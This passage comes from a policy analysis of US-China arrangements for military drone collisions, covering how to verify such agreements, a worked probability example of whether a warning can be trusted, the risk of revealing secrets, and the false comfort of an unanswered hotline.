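The procedure helps mainly because it doesn't depend on an answer from Beijing. A loss-of-control light might have helped earlier, by giving the Chinese captain a reason to steer away before 2:00. None of the measures would show the Americans why their vessel turned, bring back the sailors or settle whether American drones should patrol there. If China's leaders wanted a confrontation, they could still use the deaths to justify one.

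### Lies, secrets and false comfort

Promises about software are hard to check because a drone's owner could install a new program within hours of an inspector approving the old one. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe a wider problem in arms control: a country has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping a promise, but what it reveals may help an enemy attack it. Kahl adds that outsiders often can't tell which drones or satellites contain AI.

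The best way to make an agreement checkable is to write rules about behavior that others can see. An American crew can check whether a Chinese drone keeps its distance, shows the agreed lights, broadcasts its position and stays out of a closed area. In a study for CNAS, Shugart warns against promises about things nobody can see, such as whether a drone is acting autonomously or what it will do if attacked. Rules for encounters are the easiest to check, while promises about human control and nuclear software are among the hardest. Those promises may still be worth making if each government already wants to keep its own weapons under control.

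A warning may also be a lie. Suppose that after the collision, a Chinese commander thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Americans are attacking. They would send a notice 95 percent of the time if it was an accident, and a false one 80 percent of the time if it was an attack, since they would lose little by lying. The commander's new estimate is 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7 × 0.95), where *a* is the chance that an attacker would send the same signal. With *a* at 0.8, the notice alone lowers his estimate only from 30 to about 27 percent.

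But if the other five vessels also stop where he can see them, the signal is much stronger. An attacker would rarely halt its own attack. If it did so only 5 percent of the time, and honest operators managed to stop their vessels 95 percent of the time, the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall to about 2 percent. In the standoff between two fleets, a commander who cared only about his ships had reason to fire first if that chance was above 20 percent. The notice alone would leave this commander's estimate above that level, but seeing the vessels stop would bring it far below.

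A truthful warning can reveal secrets too. If China had jammed the American vessel, the PLA would learn from the notice that its jamming had worked. The procedure reduces this problem by letting the owner leave out the cause, and the collision would already have revealed the vessel's position. Neither navy is likely to report a lost underwater drone that the other side may not have noticed, so the procedure would work mainly on the surface and in the air.

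Safety rules could also encourage governments to take more risks, as Beijing fears. The Pentagon might send more drones if it could explain each collision with a form. But if the US Navy's forms recorded losing control of the same type of vessel five times in a month, China could use them to show other governments that the vessel was unsafe. The agreement could also require the owner to withdraw a type of drone after a set number of incidents. That would meet part of China's objection, though Beijing would still oppose the patrols even if the drones worked perfectly.

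A channel that may go unanswered can give leaders false comfort if they count on it when deciding what risks to take. Before sending drones into a crowded strait, American planners should assume that nobody in Beijing will answer, and rely on steps they can take alone, such as radio warnings and stopping their own vessels. CNAS also says that either side might drop the rules for drones in a full crisis, and recommends letting each side openly suspend most of those rules. If China announced a suspension, American captains would at least know not to expect its drones to keep their distance.
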